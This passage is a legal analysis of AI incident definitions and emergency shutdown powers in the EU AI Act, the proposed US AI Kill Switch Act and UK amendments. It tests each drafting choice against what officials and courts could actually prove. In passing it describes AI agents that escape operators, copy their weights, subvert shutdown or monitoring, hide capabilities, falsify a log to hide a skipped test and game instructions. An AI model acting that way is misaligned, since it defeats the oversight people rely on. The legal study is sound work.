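The provider must generally report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Article 73 therefore contains two standards of proof below certainty, reasonable likelihood and suspicion, and the lower one applies when the harm is most serious.

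The draft guidance contains a garbled parenthesis that seems to equate reasonable likelihood with "more probable than not". If so, the standard is a probability above 50%, which is stricter than the threshold for either length of freeze in the earlier invented example. A legislature could reasonably require only suspicion for a hold of a few hours and this stricter standard for an extension.

But Article 73 applies the "reasonable likelihood" standard only to the causal link. The provider already knows that somebody has died or that a power station has stopped, and asks whether its system was responsible. In a freeze, the uncertain facts would instead be whether anyone can still stop the system and whether it can move the money in a particular account. A drafter who copied the standard would have to apply it to those facts.

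Once a report arrives, the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety, has seven days to take appropriate measures. Up to 22 days can therefore pass between the provider learning of an ordinary incident and the authority acting on it, or up to nine days for an infrastructure incident. Providers can shorten the wait by filing an incomplete first report. Even so, the timetable suits a product recall and would be far too slow for a freeze.

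Article 73 contains a rule that would be useful in a freezing law. The provider must investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists modifying log files and disabling monitoring tools as examples of such alterations. A judge reviewing a freeze a few days later would need those logs.

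Financial firms have a narrower reporting duty. If a provider already reports under an equivalent EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission applies this rule to credit scoring and insurance pricing systems at firms covered by the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on financial firms' computer systems. Those firms report major technology failures to their financial regulators instead.

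### Unfinished guidance and postponed dates

The act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission issued a draft on September 26, 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). It took comments until November 7 and does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026. The draft is not binding and still has blanks where examples should go.

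National authorities may fill the gap differently. Spain's AI supervisory agency has its own guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already identified assessing the threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. Disagreement over reporting leads to some inconsistent paperwork, but if two countries applied the same freezing definition differently, the same account could be frozen in France and still usable in Spain.

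The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and from August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The regulation did not amend Article 3(49) or postpone Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still lists as applying from August 2, 2026.

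Article 73 is in force, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are not yet in force. The better reading is probably that nobody has to report under it until December 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office will also usually receive the report in place of a national authority if the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it.

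### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 contains the duty that already matters for frontier developers, and it has applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Commission is reviewing it. The act also covers companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

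Article 55 requires providers of these models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). But Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI *system*, not a *model*. A model is the trained network, while a system is the product built around it, with an interface, tools and perhaps a bank login. The European Commission acknowledges the mismatch in its draft and refers providers to the Code of Practice and to separate guidelines.

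The mismatch matters little when an agent built on the model injures someone, because the agent is a system that includes the model. It matters more when something happens to the model alone. If a thief copies the weights from a developer's server, no AI system has malfunctioned and, at first, none of the four results has occurred.

The Code's ninth commitment sets deadlines for an initial report. Three of them match Article 73: two days for harm to infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of a model's weights, whether a person takes them or the model copies itself out. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start them. Until the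 incident is resolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks.

The five-day category is the closest EU law comes to a loss-of-control limb. Unlike California's weights limb, it requires no injury. Investigators can also sometimes establish from network logs whether weights have left the developer's servers, so this test is more promising as a trigger than most of the language in either law.

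The theft of a model's weights would not be enough for a freeze by itself, because a competitor or a foreign intelligence service might steal them and never let the model near a bank account. An agent can also escape its operator without the weights being moved, if it keeps calling the developer's model over the internet. The developer may then be able to cut it off without a freeze.

The Code is also voluntary. Article 55 lets companies rely on it to show that they comply, but recital 41 of the European Union's Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that missed the five-day deadline would have broken a commitment, but the Commission would have to show a breach of the act itself to fine it. The company could argue that a theft of weights that caused no further harm is not a serious incident under Article 3(49).

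Companies may nevertheless report more than they have to. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that in September 2026 the Commission confirmed a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. Hennis, who works in AI compliance training, doubts that the event met the definition, because nobody died and no infrastructure failed. The Commission did not name the provision under which OpenAI filed, and the report is not public, so OpenAI may have relied on facts that Hennis did not have. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act did require a report on the July attack on Hugging Face but may not require one for future incidents.

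A company has some reason to report a doubtful case because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, the Commission accepts that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also requires companies to track some events that they don't have to report. Hennis notes that it uses a wider category, "near misses", for internal purposes such as reassessing a company's safety framework.

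### California and the EU compared

The table applies the six questions for any definition to SB 53 and to both of the EU's reporting duties.

| | California, SB 53 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Frontier models, above 10^26 operations | High-risk AI systems | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What conduct? | Loss of control, access to or copying of weights, listed catastrophic conduct, or deceiving the developer | Any incident or malfunction | Any incident or malfunction; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
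| What harm? | Death or injury for loss of control and weights; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion for catastrophe; increased risk for deception | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption; infringement of rights obligations | The same, but under the Code a serious cybersecurity breach is enough |
| What causal link? | Harm must result from the event; "materially contribute" for catastrophe | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect |
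| What exclusions? | Deception in tests designed to elicit it; some public information, federal activity and other software | None in the definition; research and testing before release | None in the definition; research and testing before release |
| Who decides, on what proof? | The developer, on discovering the incident; no stated standard | The provider; a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, or suspicion after a death | The provider; under the Code, reasonable suspicion of a causal link |

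Article 2(8) of the EU's act excludes from the whole act any research, testing and development done before a company releases a system or model, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion depends mainly on whether the product is on the market yet, unlike California's, which depends on what a particular test was designed to elicit. Using the EU's version for a freeze would be a mistake, because an unreleased agent that got out of a laboratory and into a payment system could do as much damage as a released one. Its developer would argue that the whole episode was testing. The exception for real-world conditions might defeat that argument, but a drafter should not rely on it.

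Neither law excludes ordinary software faults, and neither asks whether the AI system controls any money.

### What the Commission can order

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act against providers of general-purpose models. The EU's Omnibus did not change these powers, which are in Articles 88 to 94 and 101. The Commission can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. If an independent scientific panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office.

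Article 93 then allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request three kinds of measure. It can ask a provider to comply with some of its obligations. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". And it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider for refusing, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

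The wording requires the specific finding only for the milder measure. A recall, the most drastic measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's power would still be limited in practice, because it would have to act proportionately, would normally hear the provider first and could face a challenge in the EU's courts. But a drafter should reverse the arrangement, so that the most intrusive order has to meet the most demanding condition.

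The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include some systems provided by financial institutions. The Office can start an investigation on "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance", inspect premises, order access to a system and require a company to keep its data. It must send preliminary findings before it formally decides that a company has broken the rules. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has up to four months to reply. It can also restrict a system or take it off the market, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply.

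None of these powers freezes money. Officials can seal business premises and financial books during an inspection, but that does not stop the company's bank from making a transfer. The Commission's orders go to the companies that provide or use AI, not to a bank or crypto exchange that merely holds an agent's money. Recalling a model would not retrieve a copy that had already reached someone else's server, or money in a digital wallet. To freeze the money, a member state would have to use its ordinary criminal or civil law, or pass a new law.

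The AI Office might also be unable to provide evidence for such an order. Under the new Article 75a, it may use the information it collects about AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". It could hold logs showing that an agent moved money after its operator tried to stop it, yet have no clear right to give them to the judge deciding on the freeze.

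## The US AI Kill Switch Act's "covered incident"

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to restrict or shut down a system once a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill would therefore attach an emergency order to a definition of loss of control, which neither California's law nor the EU's does.

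Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It went to the House Committee on Homeland Security (Congressional Record, 2026) and was still there on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants the House to pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, it lapses and a member has to reintroduce it.

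The quotations below come from the sponsor's July 13 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The draft's long title matches the one in the Congressional Record. After the bill's introduction, Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reported the same four kinds of incident and the same thresholds and fines, and Broadband Breakfast quoted the testing exclusion word for word. The wording could still have changed slightly between the draft and the introduced bill.

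### The four limbs

Any of four events counts as a covered incident if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Limb | What must occur | Whose conduct | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Not specified | None |
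| Damage | Conduct unintended by "a developer or operator" | The AI system's | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages |
| Concealment | Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | The AI system's | None |
| Loss of control | A "loss-of-control scenario" | The AI system's | None |

An official could largely check the sabotage limb from records of whether a stop command was sent and whether something obstructed it. But anybody could be responsible for the obstruction. The concealment limb includes the words "by such technology" and the sabotage limb does not, so a court could infer that the drafters left them out on purpose. On that reading, a technician who blocked the door of the server room during a pay dispute would have caused a covered incident, even if the AI system was working normally. "Sabotage" implies intent, but "interference"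 need not, so a network fault that delayed the command might be enough.

This makes some sense for a shutdown, because if a dangerous system has to be shut down, it hardly matters who is preventing it. But it matters a great deal for a freeze, because sabotage by a human isn't evidence that an AI system controls any money. Adding "by such technology" would fix the problem.

An order from the Secretary to shut down a system is presumably a "lawful instruction" under this limb, so a company that delayed complying could be interfering with it. That would be a second covered incident and grounds for another order.

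The damage limb would cover the $200 million theft that fell outside most of California's definition. Its dollar threshold is a tenth of California's, and it does not require the harm to come from a "single incident". But the draft does not define "economic damages". If an airline's AI scheduling agent disrupted flights over a holiday weekend, the lost fares and hotel bills might exceed $100 million even though no one had lost control of the agent.

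The phrase "a developer or operator" is also ambiguous. Suppose a criminal runs an agent on a commercial model and tells it to empty company accounts. As the operator, he intended every transfer, but the developer intended none. If the limb requires only that one of them didn't intend the conduct, it covers ordinary fraud with AI tools.

The concealment limb does not require, as California's law does, that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk. Omitting that condition avoids a forecast nobody could make in an emergency, but the Act sets no other condition in its place. The coding agent that falsified a log to hide a skipped test would qualify here, though it is a doubtful case under California's law. An agent that hid an "intention" would also qualify on the limb's wording, although investigators would struggle to prove what an AI system intended, or that it intended anything.

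### "A goal that is not a goal intended"

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the system, outside testing, pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The draft then continues "including with respect to any of the following" and lists four things:

- behaving contrary to instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context";
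- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining access to its own model weights without authorisation.

US courts usually read "including" as introducing examples. On that reading, only the opening words define a covered incident, and they require no harm, no failed attempt to stop the system and no minimum duration.

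An AI customer service agent told by its operator to reduce the number of open complaints might start closing them unanswered. Under the Act, this is a loss-of-control scenario if the underlying model cost enough to train, because the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. But AI agents often follow the letter of an instruction and miss its point, and the usual remedy is to rewrite the instruction.

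The developer's lawyer could reasonably reply that "pursues a goal" must mean more than "malfunctions". A crashed server doesn't pursue a goal, and neither does a bug that prints every invoice twice. A judge might also interpret the opening words in light of the four examples, which mostly concern rules and oversight. These arguments would probably exclude the most obvious software faults from the definition. They would be less effective for AI agents, because almost any consistent misbehaviour by an agent can be described as pursuing a goal, and because none of the examples involves harm either.

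A user can also set an unintended goal. The draft elsewhere refers to "each operator or user", which suggests that a user is not necessarily an operator. If so, somebody who tricks a chatbot into writing malware has given it a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. This would count as a loss of control under the law, even though the model was doing what a person told it to do.

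The Act does not define "another high-stakes context." Hospitals and courts would presumably count, and a lawyer could argue that a payroll run or an election campaign does too. The federal government already treats financial services as critical infrastructure, so an agent that paid a bank's supplier on the wrong day, against instructions, arguably meets the first example even without that phrase.

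The loss-of-control limb is also so broad that the damage limb's $100 million threshold does not limit the power in any case where the system was pursuing a goal. Either limb is enough, and an agent that steals $200 meets the loss-of-control limb. For the threshold to matter, it would have to apply to both limbs.

The earlier Hawley and Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate used the term to define what the Department of Energy must evaluate. Under H.R. 9917, a company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the government can switch off the company's product under the same definition. The unanswered complaints might be worth reporting.

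Changing "including with respect to any of the following" to "by doing any of the following" would improve the definition considerably, because an official would then have to show one of the listed acts. The official could sometimes use logs to prove the last two, subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining access to the weights.

### The missing catastrophe

Press coverage makes the bill sound much narrower than it is. Al Jazeera's *What is the AI Kill Switch Act proposed in the US* says the bill itself requires that the unintended actions create a risk of catastrophic harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says orders would follow "catastrophic incidents". *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), which Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, refers to models that pose "an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security".

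The draft contains neither condition, nor the word "catastrophic". The most likely source of the idea is the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which describes orders against a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The closest phrase in the draft, "a credible risk of a covered incident", is in the rules on what technical controls companies must build and is not a condition for an order.

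If the sponsors meant to require a risk of catastrophe, they should say so in the text. Judges start from the text and give little weight to what a sponsor told reporters, so the press release would be little help to a company challenging an order over some unanswered complaints.

### "Determines that a covered incident has occurred"

The Secretary makes the determination, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but need not follow their advice. The draft states no standard of proof, so a Secretary who only suspected an incident, without thinking it more likely than not, could still write that they had "determined" it. The order need not set out the evidence. The Secretary must send Congress a report that includes the determination, but the draft sets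 no deadline for it.

An incident must have "occurred", so the Secretary cannot act on a risk alone, however grave. But once an incident has occurred, this requirement stays met even after the incident is over. A fault that engineers fixed in March would still meet it in October. An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary has no duty to lift it when the danger is over.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It "may include" stopping the model, ending user access, shutting the whole system down, or suspending any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the system's terms of service. The proportionality requirement should stop a Secretary from using a minor incident to remove unwelcome customers, and nothing else in the draft would.

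A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who made the order. The order stays in force during the petition. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company can be shut down for a week and lose its first appeal without receiving a reply. The smallest companies the bill covers earn roughly $500 million a year from the technology, and one of that size would lose nearly $10 million in that week. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

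The company can also ask the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order, if it files within 60 days. The draft sets no deadline for the court and no standard of review. The judges would probably apply the usual test in American administrative law, roughly whether the decision was reasonable on the record the agency had. Because the grounds for an order are so broad, the agency would often pass. Under the draft, only the company that receives the order has this right of review, not the customers whose businesses depend on its model.

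The Act requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did). This requirement is worth copying because a court that took up the case weeks later could examine that evidence rather than rely on people's recollections.

### The June 2026 export controls

Six weeks before the bill, the US government had forced the shutdown of two AI models without any such statute. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

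Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department often sends such "is informed" letters about chip exports to China, but describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

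The stated finding was that unacceptable risk, and a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), confirms that the letter mentioned it. But the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It repeated the wording of the legal test without giving facts to show that the test was met.

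Those facts came out through the two sides' competing accounts, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that gave users something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A finding with its evidence attached would have let outsiders judge between the two accounts. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, which led to suspicion that the order was a reprisal, and such a finding might have answered that suspicion too.

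The regulation was a poor legal fit for the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while the order applied to every foreign national in the world. It is also doubtful that typing a question into a model counts as receiving an export. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside export control. However, Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

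The order had no end date. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the scope again "should circumstances change", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A customer with developers in Canada had already sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

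This is a very clear case of stretch. Congress and the department wrote these provisions to keep technology from foreign armies and spies, but the government used them because of a weakness in a consumer product's safeguards. The case also means a legislature cannot avoid emergency powers over AI by declining to write them, because officials in a hurry will look for the nearest existing power.

### Supporters and critics

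The sponsors draw much the same lesson from June. In their announcement, they complain that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly", and they present the bill as a response to both that episode and the attack on Hugging Face. The draft's definition may not cover either. A partner's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5, apparently by testing for it, so the exclusion for structured testing would probably apply unless somebody had also used the bypass outside testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside an internal evaluation, so the same exclusion might apply to it.

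The supporters' best argument for a broad definition is that it lets the government act before serious harm occurs. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, says in the announcement that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If a model did that in the real world, a government that had to wait for ten deaths would act too late to prevent them. The power is also graduated, so a small incident should lead only to a small restriction. This is a good argument for having limbs without a harm threshold, but it supports the concealment limb and the specific examples of lost control much better than it supports "a goal that is not a goal intended", which mostly adds harmless cases.

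The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. This shows support for requiring companies to have a switch, but it has little bearing on when the government should be allowed to use it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and "far more likely" that it would use the power wrongly. He also expects companies to do no more than the government's minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, as its title indicates. The draft requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure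 when writing the technical rules, but not expressly when issuing an order.

Thierer's prediction of misuse would be stronger if he tied it to the Act's wording. Under that wording, a future Secretary who disliked an AI company would only need to find one occasion when its model pursued something unintended, and every large developer has had many. His point about speed is less persuasive because Anthropic disabled both models within hours of the June letter, though some intrusions would be over by then.

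Some of the bill's supporters have called for the kind of standards it lacks. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation backs the bill, criticised the June controls as "ad hoc executive actions" in place of "clear standards" (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On June 18, Lieu and three colleagues wrote to Lutnick to ask what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, and what it would take to lift the restrictions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Lieu's draft, dated 25 days later, includes neither such standards for the Secretary of Homeland Security nor conditions for lifting restrictions.

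### Who receives the order

An order goes to "the covered entity at issue". Under the draft, a covered entity must operate a covered AI system, offer it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Only a few large companies would qualify. The Secretary must update both definitions by rule every year, considering any factor the Secretary thinks relevant. Because every covered incident must involve a covered system, these updates could widen the trigger without a vote in Congress.

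The bill does not cover banks, crypto exchanges or wallet providers unless they sell AI on that scale. The "account" that the draft mentions suspending is a customer's account with the AI company. A Secretary could try to redefine "covered entity" to include banks, but the powers the bill gives over covered entities all concern controlling an AI system, and a court would probably reject an attempt to extend them to deposits.

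For some AI-controlled funds, this may be enough. If the agent that took the $200 million depends on a model running on its developer's servers, suspending that one customer's access stops the agent from deciding on further transfers, and no bystander loses the use of a bank account. This would be a better first step than a freeze, but it would not stop payments the agent had already scheduled or a simple program it had left behind to move the money on.

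The order does nothing if the agent has copied its model to a server the developer does not control, or if it runs on a model anyone can download. It also does nothing about an agent built on a cheaper model from a smaller company, though such an agent could hold just as much money. An order to whoever holds the funds would be useful in these cases, but H.R. 9917 does not provide for one.

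## The UK's proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems

In 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power with a more demanding trigger than H.R. 9917's. His new clause, NC12, was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it. A campaign group worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

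*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" in an "AI security or operational emergency". These would have included ordering the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems those centres use or deploy.

### Three conditions that must all hold

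An emergency exists under NC12 if the Secretary of State has "reasonable grounds to believe" three things:

1. there is a "security or operational compromise" to at least one relevant network and information system;
2. the use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it;
3. the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk".

H.R. 9917 arguably covers the customer service agent that closes complaints without answering them, but that agent could not trigger NC12 because it poses no catastrophic risk. Unlike H.R. 9917, NC12 also states how sure the minister must be, so a court could ask what grounds the minister had.

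The individual conditions are much looser than the structure. Suppose an engineer at a water company follows a chatbot's bad advice on configuring a firewall, and a hacker gets in and threatens a city's supply. All three conditions are probably met because the chatbot contributed to the compromise, even though shutting it down would not protect the water supply. California's phrase "materially contribute" would at least let a lawyer argue that the chatbot's contribution was too small to count.

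The definition also covers people who misuse AI, because the AI system can contribute "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". If a gang used a popular coding assistant to write ransomware and attacked hospitals with it, the minister could switch off the assistant for all its other users. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wants the power to cover malicious use of British data centres. It is reasonable for a shutdown power to cover misuse if the attack depends on the AI system. But including misuse in a power to freeze funds would remove the main reason for having a special power, because the police and courts can already pursue a gang's money.

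The trigger does not require anyone to have lost control of an AI system. The closest wording is in a separate duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies, including "superintelligent AI" and systems that can "escape human oversight". ControlAI says this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence, but the wording does not affect when the minister may act.

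"Catastrophic risk" means a risk with a "reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to" one of three outcomes: large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant degradation of Britain's security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The definition gives no figures for deaths or losses. The $200 million theft discussed under California's law would probably not qualify, since emptying one company's treasury account rarely disrupts an essential service on a large scale.

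The clause's two probability requirements also combine to set a lower bar than either sets alone. Suppose a court accepted a 30% chance that the compromise was real as reasonable grounds, and a 20% chance that a real compromise would lead to disaster as a reasonable likelihood. Both figures are invented, and neither phrase has a fixed number. The minister could then act on a 6% chance of disaster. If the disaster were the failure of the national grid, 6% might be plenty to justify switching off one AI system for a day. Closing a data centre that also ran hospital records would be much harder to justify, but the clause sets the same test for both.

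The definition is too narrow in one respect. An AI system is "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to those who provide or operate essential services. An unreleased system that broke out of its developer's data centre and attacked the power grid would therefore not meet the definition, although Miotti also said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil.

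### Parliament and the High Court

The Secretary of State would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown direction, give reasons, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. These duties are a real check on the power, and H.R. 9917 sets no deadline for its report to Congress. But a critical debate would not have ended the direction, which had no expiry date. A data centre could also have stayed shut after the emergency ended, because its operator would first have had to complete "post-mortem processes", including measures to prevent a recurrence.

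Computer Weekly reported that data centres could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, but the clause does not expressly give that right to an operator that obeys a direction. The right to apply to the court comes with a separate set of enforcement powers, and the court can cancel requirements and order compensation. The minister could use those powers if they reasonably believed that someone had broken, was breaking or might be about to break the rules on preparing for a shutdown. An operator that complied at once could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a minister's decision, but English courts do not usually award damages merely because a decision was unlawful.

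The enforcement powers amount to a second trigger that is much easier to meet. They include closing premises and turning off systems, and the rules on preparation include regular emergency exercises. Read literally, the clause would let regulations allow a minister to close a data centre that had skipped an exercise, even if no AI system had gone wrong. A court might resist that reading because the list of powers ends with "any other action necessary to control the risk arising from" an emergency, and the word "other" suggests that the earlier powers are also meant to control that risk. A freezing statute should not rely on one word to prevent this. If it lets officials freeze an account because a bank broke a procedural rule, the definition of an emergency no longer limits the power.

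### "Capable of", "could have had" and "likely to"

The House of Commons passed the Bill without NC12 on June 16, 2026, and it went to the House of Lords. There, Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed two amendments to the Bill's definitions, both listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The Bill defined an "incident" to include events "capable of having" an adverse effect, which she wanted to change to "likely to have". She also wanted to remove incidents that "could have had" a significant impact from the definition of a "data centre incident".

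Suppose an AI agent in a power company's finance system ignores a stop command at 9:00. Staff cut off its access at 9:02, before it has moved any money.

| Wording | At 9:01 | At 9:03 | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capable of having" an effect | Met | Arguably still met | Arguably still met |
| "Could have had" an effect | Met | Met | Met |
| "Likely to have" an effect | Met if the agent was about to make payments | Not met | Not met |

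"Capable of" covers nearly any fault in an important system, because it includes effects that are possible but improbable. "Could have had" describes what might have happened, which remains true even after staff fix the problem. "Likely to have" describes the danger at a particular moment, so it can stop being true once the problem is fixed. A freeze needs wording like this last phrase, because otherwise an official could renew it indefinitely over a fault that lasted only two minutes.

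"Likely" is still imprecise. In *Re H*, a 1996 child protection case, the UK's highest court read "likely" harm to mean a real possibility that could not sensibly be ignored, even one well below 50%. A drafter who means "more likely than not" should write that.

The broader wording suits the reporting of near misses. On October 12, the government said it would look at how companies could identify and report them, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

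Baroness Kidron used "capable of" for another purpose, in a clause that first appeared in the UK Parliament's *Running List* of August 21. The clause would have required providers of certain AI products to show that their products were "not capable of" crossing a series of red lines, and the government's AI Security Institute to approve each product before its UK release. The red lines include evading human oversight or shutdown, and autonomously "acquiring compute or other resources" to an extent that puts data at risk.

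It is very hard to prove that a model is incapable of something, so perhaps few products would pass. But Kidron's wording about acquiring resources comes closer to the problem of AI-controlled funds than anything in NC12. If the wording referred to what a system has done, rather than what it can do, it would describe something investigators could look for in payment records.

### The Lords version and the government's refusal

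Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled his own version of NC12 in August, and Kidron added her name. His version keeps the three conditions and the standard of proof, but extends the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, as well as to data centres, and sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison for breaking them. It also covers an AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not anyone has released it, which largely closes the gap for systems still under development.

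The new version has a drafting mistake in its safeguards. Clement-Jones inserted a subsection on penalties without updating all the cross-references, so the duty to tell operators about the High Court applies when the minister uses "powers under subsection (6)", which now contains only the penalties. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but an operator whose premises the minister had just closed would first have to persuade a judge to do so.

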